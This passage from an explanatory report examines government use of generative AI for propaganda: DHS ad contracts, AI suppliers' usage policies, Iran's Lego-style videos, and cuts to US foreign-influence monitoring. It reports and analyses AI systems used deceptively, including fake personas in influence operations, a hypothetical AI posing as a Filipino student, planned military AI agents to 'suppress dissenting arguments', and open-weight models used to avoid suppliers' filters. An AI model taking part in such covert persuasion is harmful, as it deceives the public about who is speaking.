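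By November 2025 the contracts totaled $220 million, with $143 million for Safe America Media and $77 million for People Who Think. Reports differ on the most the department could spend. The Daily Wire gives $240 million, while NOTUS cites a watchdog group's figure of $440 million.

Most of the money in such contracts pays for airtime, and the contractor keeps a commission. *Letter from Sen Blumenthal and Sen Welch to Secretary Mullin* (Blumenthal and Welch, 2026) cites a Politico report that Safe America Media received at least $15.2 million in commissions and People Who Think at least $7.7 million. These commissions total about a tenth of the contracts' value.

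Safe America Media hired other firms whose names do not appear in federal contracting databases. One was the Strategy Group, which had made advertisements for Noem's 2022 campaign for governor of South Dakota. Its chief executive, Ben Yoho, is married to Tricia McLaughlin, who was then the department's spokeswoman and ran the office that paid for the advertising campaign. McLaughlin told ProPublica that she had recused herself because of the conflict of interest, and the department said it had no say in whom its contractors hired. But Public Citizen's *DHS Assistant Secretary’s Husband Benefited from a Multi-Million-Dollar DHS Advertising Contract* reports that a television station's official filing names her as the department's contact for the advertisements. The filing raises doubts about how complete her recusal was, but it doesn't prove that she helped her husband's firm.

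The Strategy Group earned much less than the $143 million that the Democrat Adam Schiff suggested at a Senate hearing. It invoiced $226,137 for five film shoots, 45 video advertisements and six radio advertisements, plus a $60,000 signing bonus, according to Axios' *Noem ad rep accuses Senate Dems of false smears* (2026). The expenses included $20,000 for hiring horses, one of which Noem rode in a spot filmed at Mount Rushmore.

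Those invoices also show that generative AI could have saved little money. The 51 advertisements cost about $4,400 each, and making them all with software for free would have saved the department about 0.1% of the contracts' value. Other subcontractors may have charged more for production, but most of the money would still have gone to airtime and commissions. Generative AI matters much more for posts on official accounts, where production is nearly the whole cost.

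Firms with political ties also placed the advertisements. Safe America Media hired Smart Media Group to place them, and a Smart Media Group subsidiary had received more than $329 million from Trump's political action committee in 2024, according to Welch and Blumenthal (2026), in *Sens. Welch and Blumenthal Letter to Smart Media LLC*. NOTUS found that the department spent an estimated $100,000 to show one video on Facebook and Instagram to users interested in Latin music, football and Mexican food. That targeting fits a message to immigrants better than advertising on "Fox & Friends", a morning show popular with conservatives.

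### The hearing and its aftermath

On 3 March 2026 Noem told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the contracts "went out to a competitive bid" and that career officials had chosen the winners. In its own records, the department described the process as "other than full and open competition". John Kennedy, a Republican senator, told her the advertisements had been effective "in your name recognition". Noem also said Trump had approved the campaign. Trump later said, "I didn't know about it," according to The Intermountain (2026).

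Two days after the hearing, Trump announced that Markwayne Mullin would replace her, PolitiFact reported. Besides the campaign, she was in trouble for claiming, without factual support, that two American citizens whom immigration agents had shot dead in Minneapolis were domestic terrorists.

The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, opened an investigation into the campaign and later widened it to other contracts, according to The Daily Beast. Before Noem left, he had told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office, Welch and Blumenthal (2026) write in *Sens. Welch Blumenthal Letter to OIG Cuffari re DHS Ad Campaign*. In June, Mullin said he had cancelled most contracts awaiting approval when he arrived, but was letting existing ones continue while the inspector general reviewed them, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Chief Mullin Says He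 Canceled Most Contracts Left by Noem* (2026). The investigation has no known outcome.

McLaughlin's successor, Lauren Bis, defended the campaign, saying it ran in eight countries and reached more than 46 million people. The department also credited it with helping to secure the border and persuading people to leave. But arrests, deportations and new border rules could have had the same effects, and reach doesn't show that anyone changed their plans. *Noem Ad Blitz Benefits Media Firms Linked to Trump Campaigns* (Sanchez and Fan, 2026) cites data and experts that cast doubt on the campaign's effectiveness.

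It is unknown whether anyone used generative AI in the campaign. The Mount Rushmore spot came from a real shoot with a film crew and horses, and the published invoices list ordinary production work. But an editor who turned five shoots into 45 videos could have used AI for backgrounds or voices without listing it on an invoice. Federal databases omit subcontractors, so outsiders don't know which firms to ask.

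### What suppliers' policies forbid

Companies that make generative AI have their own rules on political persuasion, and some of these rules are stricter than the propaganda rider. The table describes the rules that five companies had published by the end of 2025. Companies often revise these rules, and an agency's contract may set different terms.

| Supplier | Political persuasion | Imitating real people | Government customers |
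|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No general ban, but forbids "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" meant to deceive | Forbidden if undisclosed and meant to deceive | May allow exceptions for any user if public benefits outweigh harms |
| Adobe | No general ban, but forbids deceptive content that could cause real-world harm | Forbidden if deceptive | No general exemption |
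| OpenAI | Forbids "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference" | Forbids realistic likenesses without consent that "could confuse authenticity" | National security uses need OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic | Allows political writing, but forbids deception and the targeting of voters | Forbidden if deceptive | Contracts may "tailor use restrictions" to an agency's mission and legal powers |
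| xAI | No specific ban on campaigning, but users must obey the law and do no harm | Forbids violations of privacy and publicity rights | No general exemption |

OpenAI's ban on campaigning looks the strictest, but it is unclear whether a government that promotes its own policy is campaigning. A clip telling people how to vote would clearly break the ban. But an agency could argue that a video praising deportations explains policy, much as it would argue to the Government Accountability Office.

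The rules on likenesses are easier to apply. The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong would have broken OpenAI's rules, because it looked real and she had not agreed to it. Google's rules depend on an intention to deceive, so the White House could argue that the picture was a meme.

Detection tools have linked White House pictures to both companies, though the results for Google conflicted. Neither company is known to have penalised anyone for these pictures.

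### What a supplier can enforce

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block some requests automatically, for example by refusing to depict a named politician. It is much less likely to catch a deception that depends on context. A request for the Labor Department's invented factory video would look harmless, and the developer might never connect it with the misleading post. Contracts with businesses and governments also commonly limit a supplier's right to read or keep customers' requests, which is reasonable when officials handle confidential information.

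A supplier that discovers a breach of its licence may not be free to cut off the customer. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for US federal agencies, has standard terms for commercial software. Under those terms, a supplier that thinks an agency has broken its licence must pursue a legal claim and keep providing the service in the meantime.

Suppliers also have reason to fear losing the government's business. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the order, finding that it was probably retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. A company thinking of suspending a White House account would have to expect similar treatment, although this dispute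 was not about persuasion.

That March, the General Services Administration proposed terms that would require AI suppliers to allow any lawful government use. Under these terms, a supplier could still object to a post that broke the propaganda rider, but not to a fake that was deceptive but lawful, as the altered photograph may well have been.

Officials can also avoid a supplier's rules by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has released capable video generators this way. The developer of such a model can't see the requests, add filters later or withdraw access. Some open-weight licences forbid deception, but the developer would have to learn of a breach and sue to enforce the ban.

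A federal department would still need suitable computers and security approval, and might hesitate to use a Chinese model. A small contractor would face fewer obstacles. Strict rules on the big commercial services could therefore push the least scrupulous users towards software that leaves no watermark.

In early 2026, after the shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, more than 140 current and former Google employees and more than 30 from Adobe pressed their companies to take a stand against ICE. Google's leaders had not responded publicly when GovTech reported on the campaign, and neither company is known to have withdrawn its video tools from the Department of Homeland Security.

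In 2018, protests by thousands of employees led Google not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. But a company can abandon a custom project more easily than it can stop one agency from using a product on general sale.

### Whether suppliers should have a veto

Many people who dislike the official posts may still not want software companies to decide which lawful ones the public sees, just as few would expect a paper mill to approve the posters a government prints on its paper. Voters can remove a president, and courts can stop unlawful spending, but the public has no vote on who runs Google or OpenAI. A company could block one party's messages and allow the other's, or refuse to help with a vaccination campaign because its owner distrusts vaccines.

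Technology companies already use their power over speech in ways that the administration's critics may not welcome. In October 2025 Google and Apple removed apps that let people track sightings of ICE agents, citing safety. The employees' campaign also partly supports the case against a veto, because it targeted ICE rather than deceptive videos. If Google withdrew its tools over immigration policy, it would be judging an elected government's policy, not the honesty of a message.

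However, one supplier's refusal to sell would rarely silence the government or prevent a fake as long as officials can go to a competitor. The government speech doctrine lets officials choose their own message, but it doesn't oblige private companies to help them produce it. A government that could force companies to help would have even more power over public debate. The objection that suppliers hold a veto would be much stronger if a few companies controlled all the good tools and acted together.

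Suppliers should have narrow rules that apply to every customer. A ban on realistic fakes of identifiable people made without their consent doesn't require a company to judge immigration policy, and it would protect Noem as well as Levy Armstrong. A ban on "political campaigning" gives a company much more discretion, because it has to decide where explaining a policy ends and campaigning begins. Congress and GAO have struggled with that question since 1951, and a software company is no better placed to answer it.

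## How this differs from foreign influence operations

AI companies publish reports on customers they have banned for manipulating public opinion. The reports deal mainly with hidden networks, many working for foreign states, and contain little about governments that openly address their own citizens. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway an audience, often with the sponsor hidden. Foreign operations range from state broadcasters such as Russia's RT to secret social media campaigns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* Election interference differs from influence operations because it attacks the vote itself, for example by hacking a voter database.

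Some foreign messages carry their sponsor's name. On 15 April 2026, the Iranian embassy in Tajikistan posted an AI-made reply to Trump's picture of himself as Jesus. The reply shows Jesus punching Trump into hell. *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran* (Alpert, 2026) reports that it drew more than 17 million views within a day.

### Iran's Lego-style videos

Explosive Media, an outlet in Tehran, opened its Telegram and Instagram accounts in June 2025. Its first videos were in Farsi, had human presenters and attracted few viewers. On 7 March 2026, a week into the war with Iran, it switched to AI-generated videos in English with Lego-like figures. Many of the videos mock Trump to a rap soundtrack.

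*Explosive Media*, a report by RRM Canada, a Canadian government unit that tracks foreign information campaigns, estimates that at least 83 million users worldwide saw the videos that month. According to the report, the true figure was probably about 200 million, because platforms kept removing the videos. But it gives 83 million as the number of both users and views, so fewer than 83 million people may have seen them.

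The outlet's representative told the BBC that it has fewer than ten staff. They can make a two-minute clip in about 24 hours, according to NDTV's *As Iran's Lego-Style War Videos Go Viral, Meet The Team Behind Them*. One video showed Iranian forces capturing an American airman whose jet had come down, although US officials say special forces rescued him. An American TikTok user then told her followers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate so far".

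The representative at first denied working for the Iranian government, then admitted to the BBC that the government was a "customer". RRM Canada found that a presenter in more than twenty of the outlet's Farsi videos appears to be a man who worked on the 2024 presidential campaign of Saeed Jalili, now the supreme leader's representative on Iran's national security council. In June 2025 the man used Jalili's Telegram account to direct followers to Explosive Media. This is good evidence of a working relationship with the state, but it doesn't show that an official approved each video.

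Iranian and Russian state media shared the first Lego-style video within 12 hours. After that, the videos spread mostly without their help, since accounts in Iran and Russia produced only about 4 per cent of the views that RRM Canada counted. Much of the spread came from ordinary users and news coverage.

### The videos and the arrest photograph

The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears, probably the work of AI, makes a useful comparison.

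| Point of comparison | Lego-style videos | Altered arrest photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | An outlet that first denied working for the state | The White House, under its own name |
| What viewers could not see | The state's role | That the tears were false |
| Known reach | At least 83 million in a month, worldwide | About 2.5 million views on X by that afternoon |
| Source of credibility | Humour and existing distrust of Trump | The look of an official record |
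| Money | Government work and appeals for donations | Public salaries |
| Personal data | No special access known | Whatever the government held on a defendant |
| Power over the target | None over Trump | It had arrested her and was prosecuting her |
| Who exposed it | Journalists and a foreign government | Journalists and a forensics specialist |
| Remedy | Platforms removed videos and accounts | Her lawyers cited it in court |

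The Lego-style videos were obviously not footage of the war, but many viewers did not know about the outlet's ties to Iran. The publisher of the arrest photograph was open about its identity but did not disclose that the image was faked. If an American agency had secretly commissioned the Lego-style videos for Americans, GAO would probably have called them covert propaganda.

The White House's picture of Trump as pope got more views on X in a few hours than RRM Canada counted in a month for the foreign campaign's many videos, so a government account can match a viral foreign campaign with one post. The figures are hard to compare, though, because they cover different periods and different numbers of posts.

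Explosive Media's success was also unusual. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes nine influence operations. In one, a French advertising agency used about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenting accounts to publish and promote at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic examined drew little visible response. The operations that reached the most real people used state media, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic.

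Publishing fakes can damage a foreign state's credibility too. After an American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which Iranian authorities said killed around 170 people, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, but that checks confirmed it was authentic. The article links such disbelief to decades of official lies in Iran.

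A government can demand information about its citizens that a foreign state would have to buy or steal. CNN (2026) reported that documents leaked from a Chinese firm suggest it compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures. Such profiles are useful for lobbying or blackmail, but they would not let the firm write to millions of households about their taxes or benefits.

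The largest difference is that a government has the power to punish its own citizens. Iran can't arrest an American for a rude reply, cancel a visa or open a tax investigation, though it can frighten Americans from a distance. In 2020, according to the FBI, Iranian hackers set up a website with violent threats against US election officials.

### Iran's messages to its own public

The same Iranian state has all those powers over Iranians. Anthropic banned three accounts whose users worked for or within Iranian propaganda institutions and planned to shape opinion "at home and abroad". One account belonged to a "command room" in a seminary in Mashhad. Its operators used dozens of activists to rewrite public reports from the security services and publish them under personas with no visible link to those services. They also paid to promote the material on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

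For Iranian readers, this was a domestic persuasion campaign secretly sponsored by a state that had killed thousands of protesters before the war and then cut most people off from the internet. An American who sees a Lego-style video can look up who made it and mock it in public, while an Iranian who sees a message from the Mashhad group will find it much harder to check and much more dangerous to mock.

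Private firms also make it harder to separate foreign campaigns from domestic ones. Anthropic linked a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections to a company in Istanbul. The platform used census and electoral data on all 222 parliamentary constituencies and managed about a thousand fake accounts. Someone requested a million artificial views from it to support Malaysia's sitting prime minister. Although the seller was foreign, fulfilling that request would have helped a government influence its own public. Anthropic found no evidence that the operator had won the contract it sought with Malaysia's communications regulator.

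### The legal wall between foreign and American audiences

US law treats messages for foreigners differently from messages for Americans. The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorised the State Department to tell people abroad about the United States. Congress later restricted the use of the same material at home, and the Zorinsky Amendment of 1985 tightened those limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy*.

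By 2012 the internet had made it hard to keep such material from Americans. Congress changed the law, and since July 2013 the government's international broadcasters have been able to supply their programmes to people in the United States who ask for them, according to *Facts About Smith-Mundt Modernization* from the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America and similar services.

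This change made foreign-facing material easier to get, but Congress kept the ban on using the money to influence public opinion in the United States. The change is nonetheless often said to have legalised government propaganda against Americans. USAGM (2019) told its staff they could use the internet and social media but could not try to build American audiences, for instance by syndicating programmes through domestic outlets.

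These limits apply to the State Department and the broadcasters' governing agency, and to "no other department or agency", according to the text in FindLaw's *Clarification on domestic distribution of program material*. The Department of Homeland Security was therefore never subject to them. ICE's media team could make a video to persuade Americans to support deportations without breaking the rule that a Voice of America producer would break by making the same video.

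A 2009 law bars the Defense Department from spending money on publicity or propaganda within the United States unless Congress has specifically authorised it. Its wording closely follows the propaganda rider, so it is probably more useful against a secret military campaign at home than against the videos about the war with Iran that the Pentagon published under its own name.

Covert action means trying to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. Since 1991, Congress has forbidden the whole federal government, including the CIA, from taking any such action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". An open White House post isn't covert action, so the ban doesn't cover it. The ban also applies only to intended influence, so officials could lawfully run an operation that they expected some Americans to see, provided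 they did not mean to influence them.

### How military propaganda could return home

The US military's Special Operations Command wants AI that can spread propaganda abroad. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reports that the command's list of technology it hopes to buy within five to seven years includes groups of AI agents with specialised roles "to increase the scale of influence operations". The command says that people can't keep up with the pace of online debate, and that software could help it control narratives and "suppress dissenting arguments". There is no public evidence that the command has deployed such a system.

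Suppose a US government contractor uses AI to answer Filipino critics of American policy. The AI poses as a local student and writes in English, which many Filipinos use online. A reader in Manila shares one of its replies, and her cousin in Los Angeles sees it. An American journalist might then quote the "student" as evidence of Filipino opinion. Americans would be reading their own government's hidden propaganda, even though it wasn't aimed at them. AI would make this more likely by producing more messages.

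Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, told Biddle that its online operations "do not target the American public" and that people oversee its AI. But Americans could still see messages aimed at other people. Congress could require the military to estimate how many Americans each campaign reaches and to stop any that reaches too many. Because the campaigns are secret, the committees that oversee the military and intelligence agencies would have to check the estimates, since the public couldn't.

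### Who looks for each kind of campaign

US intelligence agencies look for foreign campaigns because they can intercept foreign communications and the law restricts spying on Americans. Before the 2024 election, US military hackers attacked the servers of at least two Russian companies that were spreading false stories in six swing states, CNN reported. The companies kept producing material until election day, though one person briefed on the operation said the attack had slowed them.

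Platforms look for fake accounts and violations of their rules. YouTube suspended Explosive Media's account in April 2026, according to RTÉ, but new accounts posting Lego-style videos appeared about as fast as platforms closed old ones. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, also removed a network of fake accounts that targeted people in foreign countries and that it linked to people associated with the US military.

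AI companies can find a campaign earlier, while its operators are still writing plans and inventing personas. Anthropic says it can't see what happens after the material is published, so it relies on other researchers to find out. It identified the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates Russian mercenaries. None of Anthropic's nine cases originated in the United States. A press officer who used a licensed tool to make a signed post would probably not show any of the warning signs Anthropic describes, because the account and the speaker would both be genuine.

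GAO, inspectors general, Congress and the courts can demand an American agency's invoices and emails, an advantage over anyone investigating the Iranian government. But their investigations usually start with a complaint about a message someone has already seen. If an American agency secretly used a network of fake accounts at home, auditors might not know there was anything to audit. A platform or an AI company would be more likely to notice first, but it might hesitate to accuse a government that regulates it and buys its products.

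### Federal monitoring of foreign influence since 2025

The second Trump administration closed or cut the main federal units that watched for foreign campaigns.

| Unit | What it did | What changed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | About 30 people tracked foreign meddling and warned social media companies | The attorney general dissolved it in February |
| Election and disinformation staff at CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency | Passed warnings to local election offices | The agency put staff on leave and paused its election work |
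| State Department's office on foreign information manipulation | Countered foreign propaganda | The department closed it in April |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the director of national intelligence | Combined intelligence and issued public warnings | The director announced in August that she would shrink it and move its work to other offices |

The administration gave several reasons. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote in her order that closing the FBI task force would free resources and "end risks of further weaponization", NPR (2025) reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended closing his department's office as a return to free speech at home, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The intelligence director's office called its centre redundant. Some critics also said the units had censored conservatives.

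Some federal work against foreign influence continued. The FBI told CNN that its counterintelligence division still pursued foreign influence cases. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reported that two intelligence officials began sharing the job of coordinating work on election threats in 2026, and that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said it would keep the existing procedure for notifying people about foreign interference. By then CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce.

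Other preparations came late. In April 2026 the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, had not yet activated their joint election team (Lyngaas, *US cyber team hasn’t been activated yet to protect midterm elections*). That year's official threat assessment was the first since Russia's 2016 campaign not to mention foreign threats to elections. CISA released its election security plan 40 days before the midterms, which election officials called too late (ABC News, *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan*, 2026). Days later, the defence secretary told military cyber and intelligence agencies to mobilise "every authorized asset" to protect election infrastructure (Oliverio, *Pentagon directs cyber, intelligence agencies to counter foreign election threats*, 2026).

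By the midterms, intelligence agencies were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns, though their channels to election officials were the weakest since 2016, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). But two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees said they were getting more information from Jay Clayton, the new intelligence chief, according to DiMolfetta's *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026).

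Even a well-staffed warning system has a weakness, because the executive branch runs it and also campaigns for its own policies. A false warning about foreign influence can itself be domestic propaganda. In July 2026 Trump said in a televised address that elections were vulnerable to foreign attack and that China had tried to influence the 2020 vote. The Chinese actions he cited involved legally acquired voter rolls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Democrats on the intelligence committees later planned how to respond if he alleged foreign interference in the midterms, according to CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react*. An independent body that published the evidence behind each warning would make false warnings harder to use as propaganda, though some of that evidence would have to stay secret.

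### Which threat is greater

People who worry more about foreign campaigns than domestic ones point out that voters can't remove a foreign government and American courts can rarely reach its staff. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, adds in *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) that China and Russia targeted congressional races in 2024 and that AI is making such campaigns harder to detect. Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, has raised a similar concern, telling The Record that foreign states could have "significant influence" on state and district races, where fewer votes decide the result.

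People who worry more about domestic persuasion than about foreign influence point to the government's money, its official accounts and its power over the people it criticises. Some conservatives had similar concerns about the government units that monitored foreign influence. CISA had alerted platforms to false posts about voting, at the urging of election officials from both parties. A platform might treat such an alert as an order, even if the post came from an American who had a right to make the false claim. This is a good reason to stop officials from asking platforms to remove Americans' posts, but not to stop them from revealing that a foreign state runs an account.

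Some proposed defences against foreign campaigns would also increase domestic persuasion. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, studied Iranian messages on the social network Bluesky and recommended that the US government run its own visual campaign against AI fakes. If that campaign reached Americans, it would raise the same questions about honesty and public money as any other official message. CSIS also recommended labels for state-sponsored posts. These labels would be fairer if they covered American agencies too.

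Domestic and foreign campaigns can also reinforce each other. CNN reported that during New York's 2025 mayoral election, Chinese state media accounts repeatedly spread Trump's attacks on Zohran Mamdani, the Democrat who won.

The domestic threat is plainly greater for an individual critic, because only her own government can prosecute her. It is much less clear which threat is greater for an election. Investigators have mostly studied the methods and extent of foreign campaigns rather than their effect, because so many other things influence votes that the effect is hard to isolate.

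Four kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

- **American reach.** Researchers would need to count how many different Americans saw each kind of message over the same period. RRM Canada's worldwide figure can't show this. If official posts reached ten times as many voters, foreign messages would have to be far more persuasive to matter as much.
- **Effects on behaviour.** An experiment that compared official posts with private ones could add a version from a named foreign state. If only the official post made critics stay at home, that would support those who fear the government more.
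- **Undetected campaigns.** Investigators could run harmless test networks, with the platforms' permission, and see how many the usual methods catch. If they missed most of them, the known foreign cases would be a poor guide to the total.
- **Use of personal records.** Auditors could check whether agencies have used citizens' records to tailor AI-written messages. If they have, the domestic threat would be much greater than the public posts suggest.
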